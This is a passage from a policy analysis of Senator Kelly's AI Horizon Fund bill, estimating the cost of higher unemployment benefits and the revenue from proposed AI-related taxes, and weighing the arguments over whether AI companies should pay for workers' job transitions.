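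### Who would get the higher benefit

The 75 percent rule probably covers every claimant, not only people displaced by AI, though published accounts of Kelly's bill don't state this explicitly. Roll Call mentions no requirement that AI caused the job loss, and the Reverend Al Sharpton's endorsement, which Kelly published, refers to people who lose work "through no fault of their own," the usual standard for ordinary unemployment insurance. Such a requirement would also make state offices investigate why each job disappeared, which was a serious problem for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also recommends a stronger safety net for workers who lose a job for any reason.

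It's also unclear whether state caps would remain. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has the same 75 percent and 26 weeks as Kelly's plan. It would pay the 75 percent only up to the state's cap, but would require each state to set its cap at no less than two-thirds of its average weekly wage. A summary from Senator Bennet (2025) describes the same rules in an earlier bill. Kelly may have borrowed his numbers from that earlier bill, and if so, he may have kept the cap as well.

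Wyden's bill applies the 75 percent to the worker's average weekly wage in her best recent quarter. Suppose a shop worker earns $13,000 in the quarter with the holiday season and $6,500 in each of the other three. She averages $1,000 a week in her best quarter, so her weekly benefit would be $750, which is more than the $625 a week she averages over the year. Using the best quarter makes no difference for someone with steady pay.

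Wyden's bill would provide longer benefits than Kelly's in a recession. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits under Wyden's bill could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Published accounts of Kelly's bill mention only 26 weeks.

### Whether states would have to agree

Congress has two main ways to get states to comply. One is the approach in Wyden's bill, which would add its minimums to the conditions a state must meet for its employers to get the federal tax credit. If Arizona refused, its employers' federal tax would rise from $42 to $420 per worker, or by more than $1.1 billion a year for about 3 million workers. States almost never accept such a penalty, so the minimums would in practice be mandatory.

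The other way is to offer states an agreement, as Congress did in 2020. The federal government paid for an extra $600 a week, which states sent out with their own benefits. But states could leave, and in the summer of 2021 about half of them, including Arizona, ended a later $300 supplement before it was due to expire. If Kelly's bill relied on agreements, the workers with the lowest benefits might not get the increase.

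The AI Horizon Fund would presumably pay for at least part of the increase, since higher benefits are among its listed uses. Most simply, states would keep paying their current benefits and the fund would add the difference. Someone who earned $1,200 a week gets $320 from Arizona and would get about $600 from Washington State. To bring the total to $900 in each state, the fund would add $580 in Arizona but only $300 in Washington, which would reward states that pay little. A state could even cut its own benefit and let the fund make up the loss. Congress prevented this in 2020 by barring states that took the supplement from cutting their own benefits, and Kelly's bill would need a similar rule.

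States would also have to update their computer systems. Congress chose a flat $600 in 2020 partly because many state systems couldn't quickly calculate a percentage of each person's wage on top of the usual benefit. A permanent program could give states more time. Wyden's bill gives them until January 2028.

### An example from Arizona

Arizona sets weekly benefits at 4 percent of a claimant's earnings in her best quarter. For a worker who earned $1,200 a week, that would be $624, but the state has capped benefits at $320 a week since 2022, so she gets less than 27 percent of her old wage. At 75 percent of her old wage, she would get $900 a week, a gain of $580 a week, or $15,080 over 26 weeks.

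Her gain would often be slightly larger, because Arizona pays benefits for only 24 weeks when the state's unemployment rate is below 5 percent. In that case, she would get $23,400 over 26 weeks instead of $7,680 over 24, a gain of $15,720.

For other wages, the result depends heavily on whether a cap remains. The last column applies Wyden's minimum cap and assumes an average weekly wage in Arizona of $1,300:

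| Previous weekly wage | Arizona benefit now | 75 percent, no cap | 75 percent, capped at two-thirds of the average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $312 | $450 | $450 |
| $1,200 | $320 | $900 | $867 |
| $3,000 | $320 | $2,250 | $867 |

Without a cap, the worker who earned $3,000 would gain $1,930 a week, 14 times as much as the worker who earned $600. That would be an odd result for a bill that Kelly presents as making rich companies share their wealth, though some supporters might accept it because AI may displace many well-paid office workers with large mortgages. A cap would avoid that result, but higher earners would then get less than the promised 75 percent.

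### What the increase would cost

One million claims like the Arizona worker's, all lasting the full 26 weeks, would cost about $15 billion more than they would now. Most claims are shorter, and at the national average of 15 weeks, the increase would be $8.7 billion.

No official cost estimate is available. A rough one is possible if the average claimant earned $1,100 a week and now gets $460. The 75 percent rule without a cap would pay $825, or $365 more. The table assumes that people claim for just as long as they would have otherwise:

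| Situation | Claimants (assumed) | Average weeks (assumed) | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, all claimants | 6 million | 15 | $33 billion |
| Recession on the scale of 2009, all claimants | 14 million | 19 | $97 billion |
| Ordinary year, only workers displaced by AI | 500,000 | 20 | $3.7 billion |

The cost in the first row alone is a little more than the $30 billion that would start the fund. A cap that reduced the average increase to $300 a week would lower the ordinary-year cost to $27 billion. The number of workers displaced by AI is a guess, but restricting the higher benefit to them would clearly save a great deal.

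Several things could raise the cost. States that now stop paying benefits after 12 weeks would have to pay for up to 26, and some people who qualify but don't claim would start doing so. Higher benefits might also lead people to stay unemployed longer.

### Do higher benefits lengthen unemployment?

Studies from before the pandemic mostly found that higher benefits lengthen unemployment, though they disagreed about how much. The economist David Card and colleagues studied Missouri from 2003 to 2013. Benefits there rose with past earnings up to a cap, so the researchers checked whether the length of claims changed at that point. They found that a 10 percent increase in benefits lengthened claims by about 3.5 percent before the Great Recession, and by 6.5 to 9 percent during the recession and its aftermath.

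If the lower figure held for Kelly's much larger increase, the average claim would grow by three to four weeks. Each extra week would cost the full $825, so the cost in an ordinary year would rise by another $15 billion to $20 billion.

Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that, with the $600 supplement, 76 percent of eligible workers could get more from benefits than from their old jobs between April and July 2020. The typical worker's benefit was 145 percent of the lost wage. If people had responded as they did in Missouri, the rate at which they found jobs should have collapsed.

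It fell much less than that. Ganong, Noel, Vavra and two colleagues used JPMorgan Chase bank records to follow people as the supplements started and stopped, and found that the payments had only a small effect on how quickly people found jobs. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues, using data from the job site Glassdoor, found that a 10 percent increase in benefits reduced job applications by 3.6 percent. Employers didn't post fewer vacancies, and there were so many applicants for each job that a modest drop in applications probably reduced employment only slightly.

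Better evidence on a recovering economy comes from 2021, when some states ended pandemic benefits in June and others kept them until September. Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared the bank records of people who had been on benefits in April. In the states that ended benefits early, the share receiving them fell by 35 percentage points more than in the other states, while the share with jobs rose by 4.4 points more. So for every eight people who lost benefits, about one found work as a result.

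Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain studied the same policy with national survey data and saw more reason for concern. They found that ending the benefits early increased by around two-thirds the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into jobs. They estimated that national unemployment would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower in July and August if every state had ended the benefits early. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a two-thirds increase in a low monthly rate still leaves most unemployed people without a job.

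The pandemic studies suggest that the Missouri estimates are too high for a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about a permanent rule. The supplements were temporary, so refusing a job meant giving up a lasting wage for a few months of extra money. Many people were also waiting for their old employer to reopen, and workers replaced by AI are much less likely to get their old jobs back. Kelly's benefit would always be available, so people might respond to it more strongly. But it would pay most people less than their old wage, whereas the $600 supplement often raised benefits above it.

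The 26-week minimum could itself lengthen unemployment in states that now stop paying benefits sooner. Missouri cut its maximum from 26 weeks to 20 in 2011, which also reduced federal extensions, so new claimants could lose 16 weeks in total. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas found that each lost week of benefits shortened unemployment by about a quarter of a week. By that estimate, raising Florida's maximum from 12 weeks to 26 would keep the average claimant out of work about three and a half weeks longer.

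Longer unemployment isn't always a waste, however. Raj Chetty estimated in 2008 that about 60 percent of the increase in unemployment caused by benefits came from people without savings who could now afford to keep looking instead of taking the first job that came along. He attributed the rest to benefits making work less worthwhile.

### The next job and household spending

There is only weak evidence that people find better jobs when they can afford to search longer. In Austria, Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber compared workers just under 40 with those just over 40, who could claim benefits for nine more weeks. The longer benefits raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 percent. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder and colleagues found instead that each additional month out of work lowered later pay by about 0.8 percent. A longer search can turn up better offers, but skills get rusty and employers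 may be wary of people who have been out of work for a long time.

These studies looked at how long benefits last rather than how much they pay, and most of the workers could return to similar jobs. A bookkeeper whose occupation is shrinking might need more time to find a different kind of work, and nobody has tested whether a 75 percent benefit would help her find it.

The evidence on spending is much stronger. In a 1997 study, Jonathan Gruber found that a 10-point increase in the replacement rate reduced the fall in a household's food spending by about 2.7 percentage points. In the 2021 study, people in the states that ended benefits early lost an average of $278 a week in benefits, earned only $14 more, and cut their spending by $145. Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer estimated that extended unemployment benefits prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013.

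This spending also helps other people. If a large call center in a small town closes because of AI, higher benefits help keep the town's shops and restaurants in business while the workers look for new jobs. This help is temporary, though. Ganong and Noel found that spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 12 percent when people ran out of benefits, even though they could predict the date. Under Kelly's rule, the Arizona worker would go from $900 a week to nothing after 26 weeks, unless she had found a job or Congress had extended her benefits.

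## How much could the taxes raise, and would it cover the spending?

No official revenue estimate for the bill is available. Roll Call asked Senator Kelly's office how much the three taxes would raise each year but had no answer when it published its report. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation normally estimate how much a tax bill would raise, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates how much a program would cost. The Congressional Research Service's analysis, which Targeted News Service reported in October, probably doesn't include a revenue estimate, because the research service explains bills and leaves those estimates to the Joint Committee.

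Rates from similar taxes can still give a rough range. On the assumptions below, the three taxes would raise between $12 billion and $74 billion a year, while the fund would need about $41 billion in an ordinary year. The taxes could therefore leave a large surplus or cover less than a third of the cost.

### How a revenue estimate works

An estimate starts with the tax base and multiplies it by the rate. It then makes two subtractions, one for changes in behavior and one for the other taxes that a new excise tax reduces:

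net revenue = base × (1 − share of base lost) × rate × (1 − offset)

Suppose companies have $100 billion of advertising revenue and Congress taxes it at 5 percent. If the tax causes a tenth of that revenue to disappear or move where the tax doesn't apply, the companies pay 5 percent of $90 billion, or $4.5 billion, instead of $5 billion.

The offset exists because a company that pays an excise tax has less money left for shareholders and employees, who then earn less and pay less income and payroll tax. The Joint Committee publishes the offset percentage every year, and in recent years it has mostly been between 20 and 25 percent. At 25 percent, the $4.5 billion tax brings the government a net gain of only about $3.4 billion.

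The fund itself would probably receive the full $4.5 billion. The Highway Trust Fund, for example, gets its share of the gasoline tax with no deduction for lost income tax, and the loss falls on the rest of the budget. The AI Horizon Fund could therefore pay for all its planned spending and still add to the federal deficit.

### Advertising

ITEP estimates that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon sold about $250 billion of ads in the United States in 2025, or 56 percent of all American advertising. Each percentage point of tax would therefore raise up to $2.5 billion a year. France's 3 percent rate would raise $7.5 billion, and Maryland's top rate of 10 percent would raise $25 billion if the companies' revenue didn't change.

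Congressman Auchincloss's 50 percent tax would in theory raise far more, about $121 billion a year on $250 billion of sales by three companies. But the companies would surely stop selling many ads if they had to hand over half the price.

Forecasts for taxes like these have been both too high and too low. Maryland's tax appears to have raised less than a quarter of the highest forecast, while Britain's digital services tax raised £358 million in its first year, 30 percent more than the government had expected.

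### AI use

Revenue from the AI-use tax is much harder to estimate because it depends on which data the law counts. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At four bytes per token, that is about 6.2 trillion of the bill's 10-kilobyte units a year, and a hypothetical charge of one cent per unit would raise $62 billion from Google alone. If the law counted only the text Google's models wrote, and that text made up 5 percent of the total, the same charge would raise about $3 billion. Both figures include use outside the United States.

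The tax would not raise the $62 billion. One cent per unit is $4 per million tokens, more than ten times the 30 cents Google then charged for a million input tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most customers would use less AI or buy it elsewhere. Gordon and Patel describe this as a tradeoff: a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. For example, a 50 percent tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $20 billion if it drove away 60 percent of them. Doubling the rate to 100 percent would raise only $10 billion if it drove away 90 percent.

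It's easier to assume that Congress would set the charge per unit to average 2 or 3 percent of the price, the rates in Representative Casar's bill. The tax base would then be AI sales in the United States. OpenAI's worldwide sales were running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's at $14 billion in February 2026. Both were growing very fast, and cloud companies sell AI too. Taxable sales of $50 billion to $200 billion seem reasonable for the tax's first years, but that range is a guess.

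### Excess profits

The estimate for the excess profits tax starts from the 2025 results of Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Together they earned about $337 billion more than their earlier average profits, or $378 billion more than a 10 percent return on capital. These totals include foreign profits and businesses that have little to do with AI, so only part would be taxable. The low case below treats about 15 percent of the smaller total as taxable, and the high case uses half of the larger one.

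| Tax and case | Tax base | Assumed rate | Assumed loss of base | Paid into the fund per year | Net gain to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, low | $250 billion | 3 percent | None | $7.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Advertising, high | $250 billion | 10 percent | 10 percent | $22.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| AI use, low | $50 billion (assumed) | 2 percent | None | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
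| AI use, high | $200 billion (assumed) | 3 percent | 5 percent | $5.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Excess profits, low | $50 billion (assumed) | 10 percent | 30 percent | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Excess profits, high | $190 billion (assumed) | 30 percent | 20 percent | $45.6 billion | $45.6 billion |
| All three, low | | | | $12.0 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All three, high | | | | $73.8 billion | $66.8 billion |

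The last column applies an assumed 25 percent offset to the first two taxes but none to the excess profits tax, which is itself a tax on income. If Congress let companies deduct the excess profits tax from their ordinary taxable income, the Treasury would lose up to 21 cents of every dollar the tax raised.

The excess profits tax accounts for most of the difference between the two totals. It raises 62 percent of the money in the high case and 29 percent in the low case. The AI-use tax, the hardest part of the bill to measure, raises less than a tenth in either case, so it may matter least for revenue.

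The high total is probably somewhat overstated because the taxes overlap. If companies paid $22.5 billion in advertising tax entirely out of profits that would otherwise count as excess AI profits, the excess profits tax would collect about $6.8 billion less.

### Warner's data center bill

The most detailed published estimate for a similar proposal is for Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which he introduced in July 2026. The bill would end the immediate deduction of equipment costs for data centers that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, unless they earn one of the top two ratings for green building. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, written by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson for the Tax Foundation, estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036.

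Even in the low case, $12 billion a year, Kelly's taxes would raise about four times as much over ten years as Warner's bill. This is because Warner's bill mostly changes when companies pay. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers. If it deducts the whole cost in the first year, it saves $21 million in tax that year. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $4.2 million a year, which also adds up to $21 million. If the deduction is spread out, the government collects $16.8 million more in the first year and $4.2 million less in each of the next four.

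As long as data center spending keeps growing quickly, the extra tax on new equipment exceeds the later deductions for old equipment. Once growth slows, the deductions catch up. Lautz and colleagues expect the bill to raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and $6.4 billion in 2030, but to lose $1.1 billion in 2036. Nearly nine-tenths of the money would come in the first four years, so the tax is a poor way to pay for a permanent program.

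The total also depends on how many data centers would lose the deduction. The estimate falls to $17.5 billion if 35 percent of data centers pass the 20 percent AI threshold and a quarter of those that would otherwise lose the deduction have a green rating. It rises to $46.6 billion if 70 percent pass and none has a green rating.

These are all conventional estimates, which allow for changes in behavior but hold the size of the economy fixed. In a dynamic estimate, which lets the economy shrink or grow, the central figure drops from $29.9 billion to $18.2 billion. The bill would make the economy less than 0.05 percent smaller in the long run, but even that would reduce income and payroll tax revenue by billions of dollars over a decade. A dynamic estimate of Kelly's taxes could also be lower than the figures above, particularly for the AI-use tax, because that tax would raise businesses' costs.

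### Wyden's tax on data center revenue

Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a broader set of data center taxes. His plan, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published as a white paper on 6 August, would end several tax breaks and add a tax on data center operators' revenue. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Wyden asked for suggestions on how to spend the money, and his own priority is to help people whom AI harms economically. His tax could therefore become an alternative source of money for a fund like Kelly's.

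The paper gives only a "low single-digit" rate, so nobody can estimate the revenue with much confidence. Critics have focused on what such a rate could do to profits, as in Michel's (2026) *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*. A 4 percent tax on revenue takes 40 percent of a company's profit if it earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales, and 200 percent if it earns only 2 cents.

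That is a problem for operators with thin margins, but less of one for the biggest operators. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of about 35 percent of its sales in 2025, so a 4 percent tax would take around 11 percent of that profit. Wyden would also exempt small data centers.

### A simpler estimate

Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that large data centers use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. Raising that much would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used in 2023.

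Her figure therefore looks like a base multiplied by a rate, with no reduction for changes in behavior or the offset and no increase for growth since 2023. A 25 percent offset alone would reduce it to $1.32 billion. If Kelly's office publishes a revenue figure, readers could check whether it includes these adjustments.

### The $30 billion start-up money

The fund would have to repay its $30 billion start-up appropriation, but no repayment schedule or interest rate is available. The annual payment could vary a good deal:

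| Repayment period (assumed) | Annual payment without interest | Annual payment at 4 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $3.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 20 years | $1.5 billion | $2.2 billion |

A $3 billion payment would take 25 percent of the fund's receipts in the low case and about 4 percent in the high case. Warner's bill would raise roughly the same amount in an average year, so its revenue would do little more than repay Kelly's start-up costs.

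The start-up money might run out before the taxes began. Casar's tax would begin a year after his bill became law, and Kelly's taxes could need a similar delay while the Treasury wrote the rules. If the higher unemployment benefits began at once, the $30 billion would cover a little over nine months of the spending estimated below, even without any repayments.

If receipts then fell short, the fund could delay repayment, cut its programs or ask Congress for more money. Unemployment benefits would be hard to cut because people who qualified would have a legal right to them, so grants for jobs and training would probably shrink first.

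The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which pays benefits to sick coal miners, shows what can happen to a fund that borrows. For many years, the coal tax that supports it didn't cover the benefits and the interest on earlier loans, so the fund kept borrowing from the Treasury. By 2008 it owed roughly $10 billion. Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of the debt, but the fund later had to borrow again.

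Unemployment insurance has a stricter system. When a state runs out of money for benefits, it can borrow from the federal government. If it takes too long to repay, federal law automatically raises the tax on its employers. California borrowed heavily during the pandemic, and its employers owed an extra $84 per worker for 2025. Kelly's bill could similarly raise its technology taxes whenever the fund fell behind on repayment. That would protect the Treasury, but the increase might come just as the companies' profits were falling.

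### Good years and bad years

The fund's largest expense would probably be the higher unemployment benefits, which could cost about $33 billion in an ordinary year and $97 billion in a severe recession if every claimant got them. The next table also includes $3 billion for repayment and $5 billion for jobs and training, enough for 100,000 service posts at an assumed $50,000 each. Its recession figures are based on the assumption that advertising revenue falls by 10 percent, excess profits fall by half and AI use stays the same.

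| | Receipts | Spending | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, low case | $12 billion | $41 billion | $29 billion short |
| Ordinary year, high case | $74 billion | $41 billion | $33 billion surplus |
| Recession year, low case | $10 billion | $105 billion | $95 billion short |
| Recession year, high case | $49 billion | $105 billion | $56 billion short |

The fund would run short in a severe recession even with receipts in the high case. In an ordinary year, whether it could cover its spending depends as much on who gets the higher benefits as on how much the taxes raise. If only workers displaced by AI got them, the benefits might cost $3.7 billion and total spending would be about $12 billion, which receipts in even the low case would roughly cover.

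Digital advertising has held up fairly well in some past downturns. It fell by only about 3 percent in the United States in 2009 and grew in 2020, partly because advertisers were moving money online from newspapers and television. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon now have more than half of the whole advertising market, so they have less left to take from others in the next recession. Online advertising fell by about a quarter in two years after the dot-com crash, when many advertisers were themselves internet companies.

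Profits are much less stable. Federal corporate tax receipts fell 55 percent, from $304 billion in fiscal year 2008 to $138 billion in 2009. Excess profits can fall even faster, because the normal return that the tax exempts stays about the same when profits drop. Meta's advertising revenue fell only about 1 percent in 2022, but its profit fell 41 percent as its costs rose. Its profit above a 10 percent return on capital fell about 60 percent, from $26.5 billion to $10.7 billion.

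Meta's share price fell by 64 percent that year, while its profit fell by less and its advertising revenue changed far less. The drop in AI shares in the fall of 2026 likewise doesn't mean that Kelly's taxes would have raised less by the same percentage, because share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years. But it shows how quickly expectations about AI profits can change, and a ten-year revenue forecast would depend on those expectations.

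Unemployment caused by AI could affect the fund quite differently from an ordinary recession. If companies replaced many of their workers with AI, developers and chipmakers might earn more just as more people claimed benefits. The excess profits and AI-use taxes would then bring in extra money when the fund needed it. This is the strongest argument for paying for worker transitions with taxes on AI, but it depends on AI companies keeping the gains. Competition could instead drive down AI prices, so that most of the benefit went to the companies that cut staff, many of which the tax would not cover. Advertising revenue might also fall if people who lost their jobs bought less.

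Rep. Casar's proposal deals with part of the problem by raising the tax rates when unemployment rises. But PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which could cut off the money during a crisis.

The fund could also save in good years. In the high case, it would have $66 billion after two ordinary years, enough to cover the shortfall in one severe recession year. But Congress would have to leave that money alone while it built up, and covering one year might not be enough, since unemployment stayed high for several years after 2008.

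## Should AI companies pay for workers' transitions?

People who want AI companies to pay for workers' transitions give several reasons, and each supports a somewhat different tax. If the companies owe the public a share of their gains, Congress should tax their profits. If they should pay for the harm AI does to workers, a tax on layoffs would make more sense. Many opponents accept that some workers will need help but want the money to come from taxes that all industries pay.

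### Do the winners owe something to the losers?

The most common argument for making AI companies pay is fairness. AI may make the country richer overall while putting some people out of work, and those who gain can afford to compensate the workers who lose their jobs. In the endorsements Senator Mark Kelly published, the Reverend Al Sharpton says companies that profit from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces. Julie Su, who ran the Labor Department under President Biden, said much the same about the 2025 roadmap in the Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents ‘AI for America’ roadmap*.

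*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) adds that developers built their models from knowledge that people had accumulated over centuries. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when a few tycoons took most of the gains and the United States had no income tax to share them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made a moral case in January 2026, writing that the "extreme levels of inequality" AI could cause "justify a more robust tax policy," as quoted by Roll Call.

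But most of the gains from AI may go to the businesses that use it and their customers. Suppose an insurer pays $20 million a year for AI that replaces claims staff who cost $100 million a year. The insurer gains $80 million, while the AI company gains only its profit on the $20 million. If competition makes insurers cut their premiums, customers get most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If AI is similar, a fair system would charge everyone who benefits, which is roughly what general taxes do.

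AI could turn out differently if a few companies control the best models and can charge high prices for them. Kelly's excess profits tax suits this uncertainty fairly well, because it would raise a lot of money only if the companies made large profits.

Robb asks why AI developers should pay a higher rate than companies in other industries, since the corporate income tax would already take more from them if they became very profitable. Some of the largest technology companies pay far less than the 21 percent rate, but that is mainly an argument for limiting their deductions. There is also a precedent for using general revenue instead, because Congress helped workers who had lost their jobs to imports that way and didn't charge the importers.

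### Should companies pay for the harm?

Jon Shirley, the former Microsoft president, says in his endorsement that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause." Wamhoff and colleagues discuss job loss as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Pollution is the usual example, and a tax equal to the damage it causes gives a factory a reason to pollute less.

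Most of what a worker loses in a layoff doesn't fit this definition. When a bakery wins customers by making better bread, its competitor may have to lay people off, but few people would want to tax the bakery for that. Layoffs impose some costs on outsiders, though. Suppose a laid-off worker collects $12,000 in unemployment benefits and pays $6,000 less in tax while she looks for a job. Her layoff costs other people $18,000, whether her employer replaced her with AI or moved her job overseas. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued that employers should pay for unemployment benefits through a tax on layoffs, so that they take this cost into account.

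Leahey said that linking technology with economic harms is difficult under Kelly's bill. A layoff tax would avoid that problem, whereas none of Kelly's three taxes depends on whether anyone has lost a job. Unemployment insurance already includes a weak layoff tax, since layoffs raise an employer's later tax rate.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, the Tax Foundation's Muresianu proposes reducing or ending that link. He argues that it makes employers reluctant to hire people they might have to let go, such as those changing careers. If he is right, the link would work against a program meant to help people change careers.

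Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a tax on replacing workers with AI would also be hard to apply. A call center that replaces its staff with chatbots is an easy case, but a law firm might simply hire fewer new associates. Congress could instead tax any company that uses machines for work people could do, but it would have to list that work and keep updating the list.

A looser link can be enough when a tax is meant only to raise money. The coal tax that pays for black lung benefits is based on how much coal a company sells, which doesn't measure anyone's illness but is at least related to how much mining its workers do. Advertising revenue has no comparable connection to lost office jobs.

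### Would AI shrink the tax base?

Another argument for taxing AI is that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. According to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal tax revenue and the individual income tax about 49 percent. Roughly a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, so the part from wages and retirement income is about 39 percent of federal revenue, which brings labor's total to 75 percent.

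According to Bloomberg Tax, the Congressional Budget Office expects the corporate income tax to raise $404 billion in 2026, compared with $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes. The nonprofit Windfall Trust estimates that in the worst case, worker displacement could reduce tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent.

In a recent study, the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner are more optimistic. As Gordon and Patel describe it, AI improves the federal budget in every scenario the three modeled. After three decades, debt is lower by 39 to 49 percent of GDP than it would otherwise be. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy.

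This can happen because a growing economy can produce more revenue even if the government collects a smaller share of it. In the imaginary economy below, the government taxes wages at 25 percent and income from capital at 15 percent:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $70 | $65 |
| Income from capital | $30 | $65 |
| Tax on wages | $17.50 | $16.25 |
| Tax on income from capital | $4.50 | $9.75 |
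| Total revenue | $22 | $26 |
| Revenue as a share of income | 22 percent | 20 percent |

The result depends on growth. If total income reached only $105, with $60 of it from wages, revenue would fall to $21.75. AI that replaced workers without making the economy much more productive could therefore reduce tax revenue.

In the study's projections, the debt would still rise from about 100 percent of GDP today to at least 126 percent by 2056. The AI Horizon Fund wouldn't help limit the debt, because it would spend its revenue on new programs. Someone who worries that AI will leave too little money for Medicare or defense should want the revenue from an AI tax to go into the general budget. Gordon and Patel would rather tax all capital income more heavily. They warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had solved the problem.

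### Should the money be ready before the losses come?

Many of the bill's supporters want Congress to act early. Jason Goldman, who built internet platforms before he worked in the White House, says in his endorsement that policy on those platforms came years after the consequences. *The Case for Taxing AI*, an essay reposted on the website Kritik Bakis, similarly argues that governments should prepare good options now rather than improvise later.

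Muresianu replies that AI could have a wide range of effects and that Congress shouldn't design taxes for the most extreme ones. The Reason Foundation adds that people overestimate how well they can predict the future of work. In its view, change that looks sudden in hindsight is usually gradual, which gives workers time to adapt.

The pandemic suggests that the government can raise money faster than it can prepare the systems to distribute it. Congress approved the $600 weekly unemployment supplement in March 2020, within weeks of the first shutdowns, and borrowed to pay for it. States took much longer to adapt their computer systems. The government could modernize those systems, test training programs and write rules for higher benefits now, then add the money when job losses appear. Passing a dedicated tax in advance would make more sense if Congress expected displacement to last for many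 years, because borrowing is a poor way to pay for a permanent program.

### Should taxes treat all industries alike?

Tax economists generally prefer neutral taxes, which don't favor one industry or way of doing business over another. Suppose one bank cuts 100 jobs by using AI and another cuts 100 jobs by moving them to India. The workers need the same help, but only the first bank's supplier might owe Kelly's AI-use tax. Muresianu says it would have been strange to slow down railroads in the 19th century, or inventory software in the 1980s, by taxing them.

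He would rely more on taxing consumption, for example through a value-added tax, which nearly every other developed country has. This tax would also cover AI services. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, similarly told Bloomberg Tax that people will still earn and spend money in an economy with AI, so governments can still tax income and consumption. A value-added tax would raise money reliably, but laid-off workers would also pay it when they spent their unemployment benefits.

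Supporters of AI taxes reply that current law already favors machines. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with a worker who earns $50,000 a year for ten years. A company can deduct the whole cost of the machine in the first year, which saves it $105,000 in tax at the 21 percent rate. It deducts the worker's pay as it goes, which saves it $10,500 a year. Muresianu says the tax code doesn't favor automation, because companies can deduct all of a worker's pay but still have to spread their deductions for many long-lived investments over time.

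Both are partly right, and much of their disagreement depends on whether the company borrows to buy the machine. A company that pays cash deducts the money when it spends it, just as it does with wages. If the company in Wamhoff and colleagues' example instead takes out a loan and repays it over the ten years, it gets the full deduction long before it has paid for the machine, and can often deduct the interest as well. Limiting interest deductions would reduce this advantage for every kind of machine, not only AI.

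The two sides are closest on excess profits. Muresianu says the corporate income tax could focus on "supernormal" profits if companies could deduct all their costs at once, and Korinek and Lockwood also favor taxing returns above the normal level. Their reasoning supports the idea behind Kelly's excess profits tax, but not the decision to apply it only to AI firms. Applying the tax to all industries would also spare the government from having to define "AI firm."

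### Would the taxes slow productivity?

Higher productivity is the main reason living standards rise over time, so a tax that discourages useful AI could make the country poorer. Bloomberg's editorial board accepts in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) that many jobs will disappear, but says trying to prevent this is the wrong response. The Reason Foundation objects to taxing computing like cigarettes, since computing also helps people find new medicines and solve engineering problems. Ostertag argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a tax on computing would also drive investment abroad and do little for workers.

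These critics mostly have in mind taxes on AI use or computing power. Kelly's AI-use tax would have this effect to some degree, but his advertising tax and a well-designed tax on excess profits wouldn't make it more expensive for a hospital to use AI. Robb worries instead that taxing AI developers' profits would take money they could otherwise invest in staying ahead of China. That matters most for companies that can't easily raise money from investors.

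The damage from the AI-use tax would depend on its size. AI prices have been falling so quickly that customers might hardly notice a small tax. If the price of a given AI task halves every year and customers bear the whole tax, a 3 percent tax delays each price cut by about 16 days, and a 50 percent tax by seven months.

For the same reason, a small tax wouldn't save many jobs. An employer that could replace a $50,000 worker with $5,000 of AI would still do so if a 3 percent tax raised the cost to $5,150. This is Gordon and Patel's tradeoff between raising money and reducing AI use. Representative Casar says his own AI tax would both slow job losses and pay for a jobs program, but at 2 or 3 percent it would mostly pay for the program. Kelly's bill is easier to defend as a way to raise money than as a way to protect existing jobs.

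### How much displacement is there to pay for?

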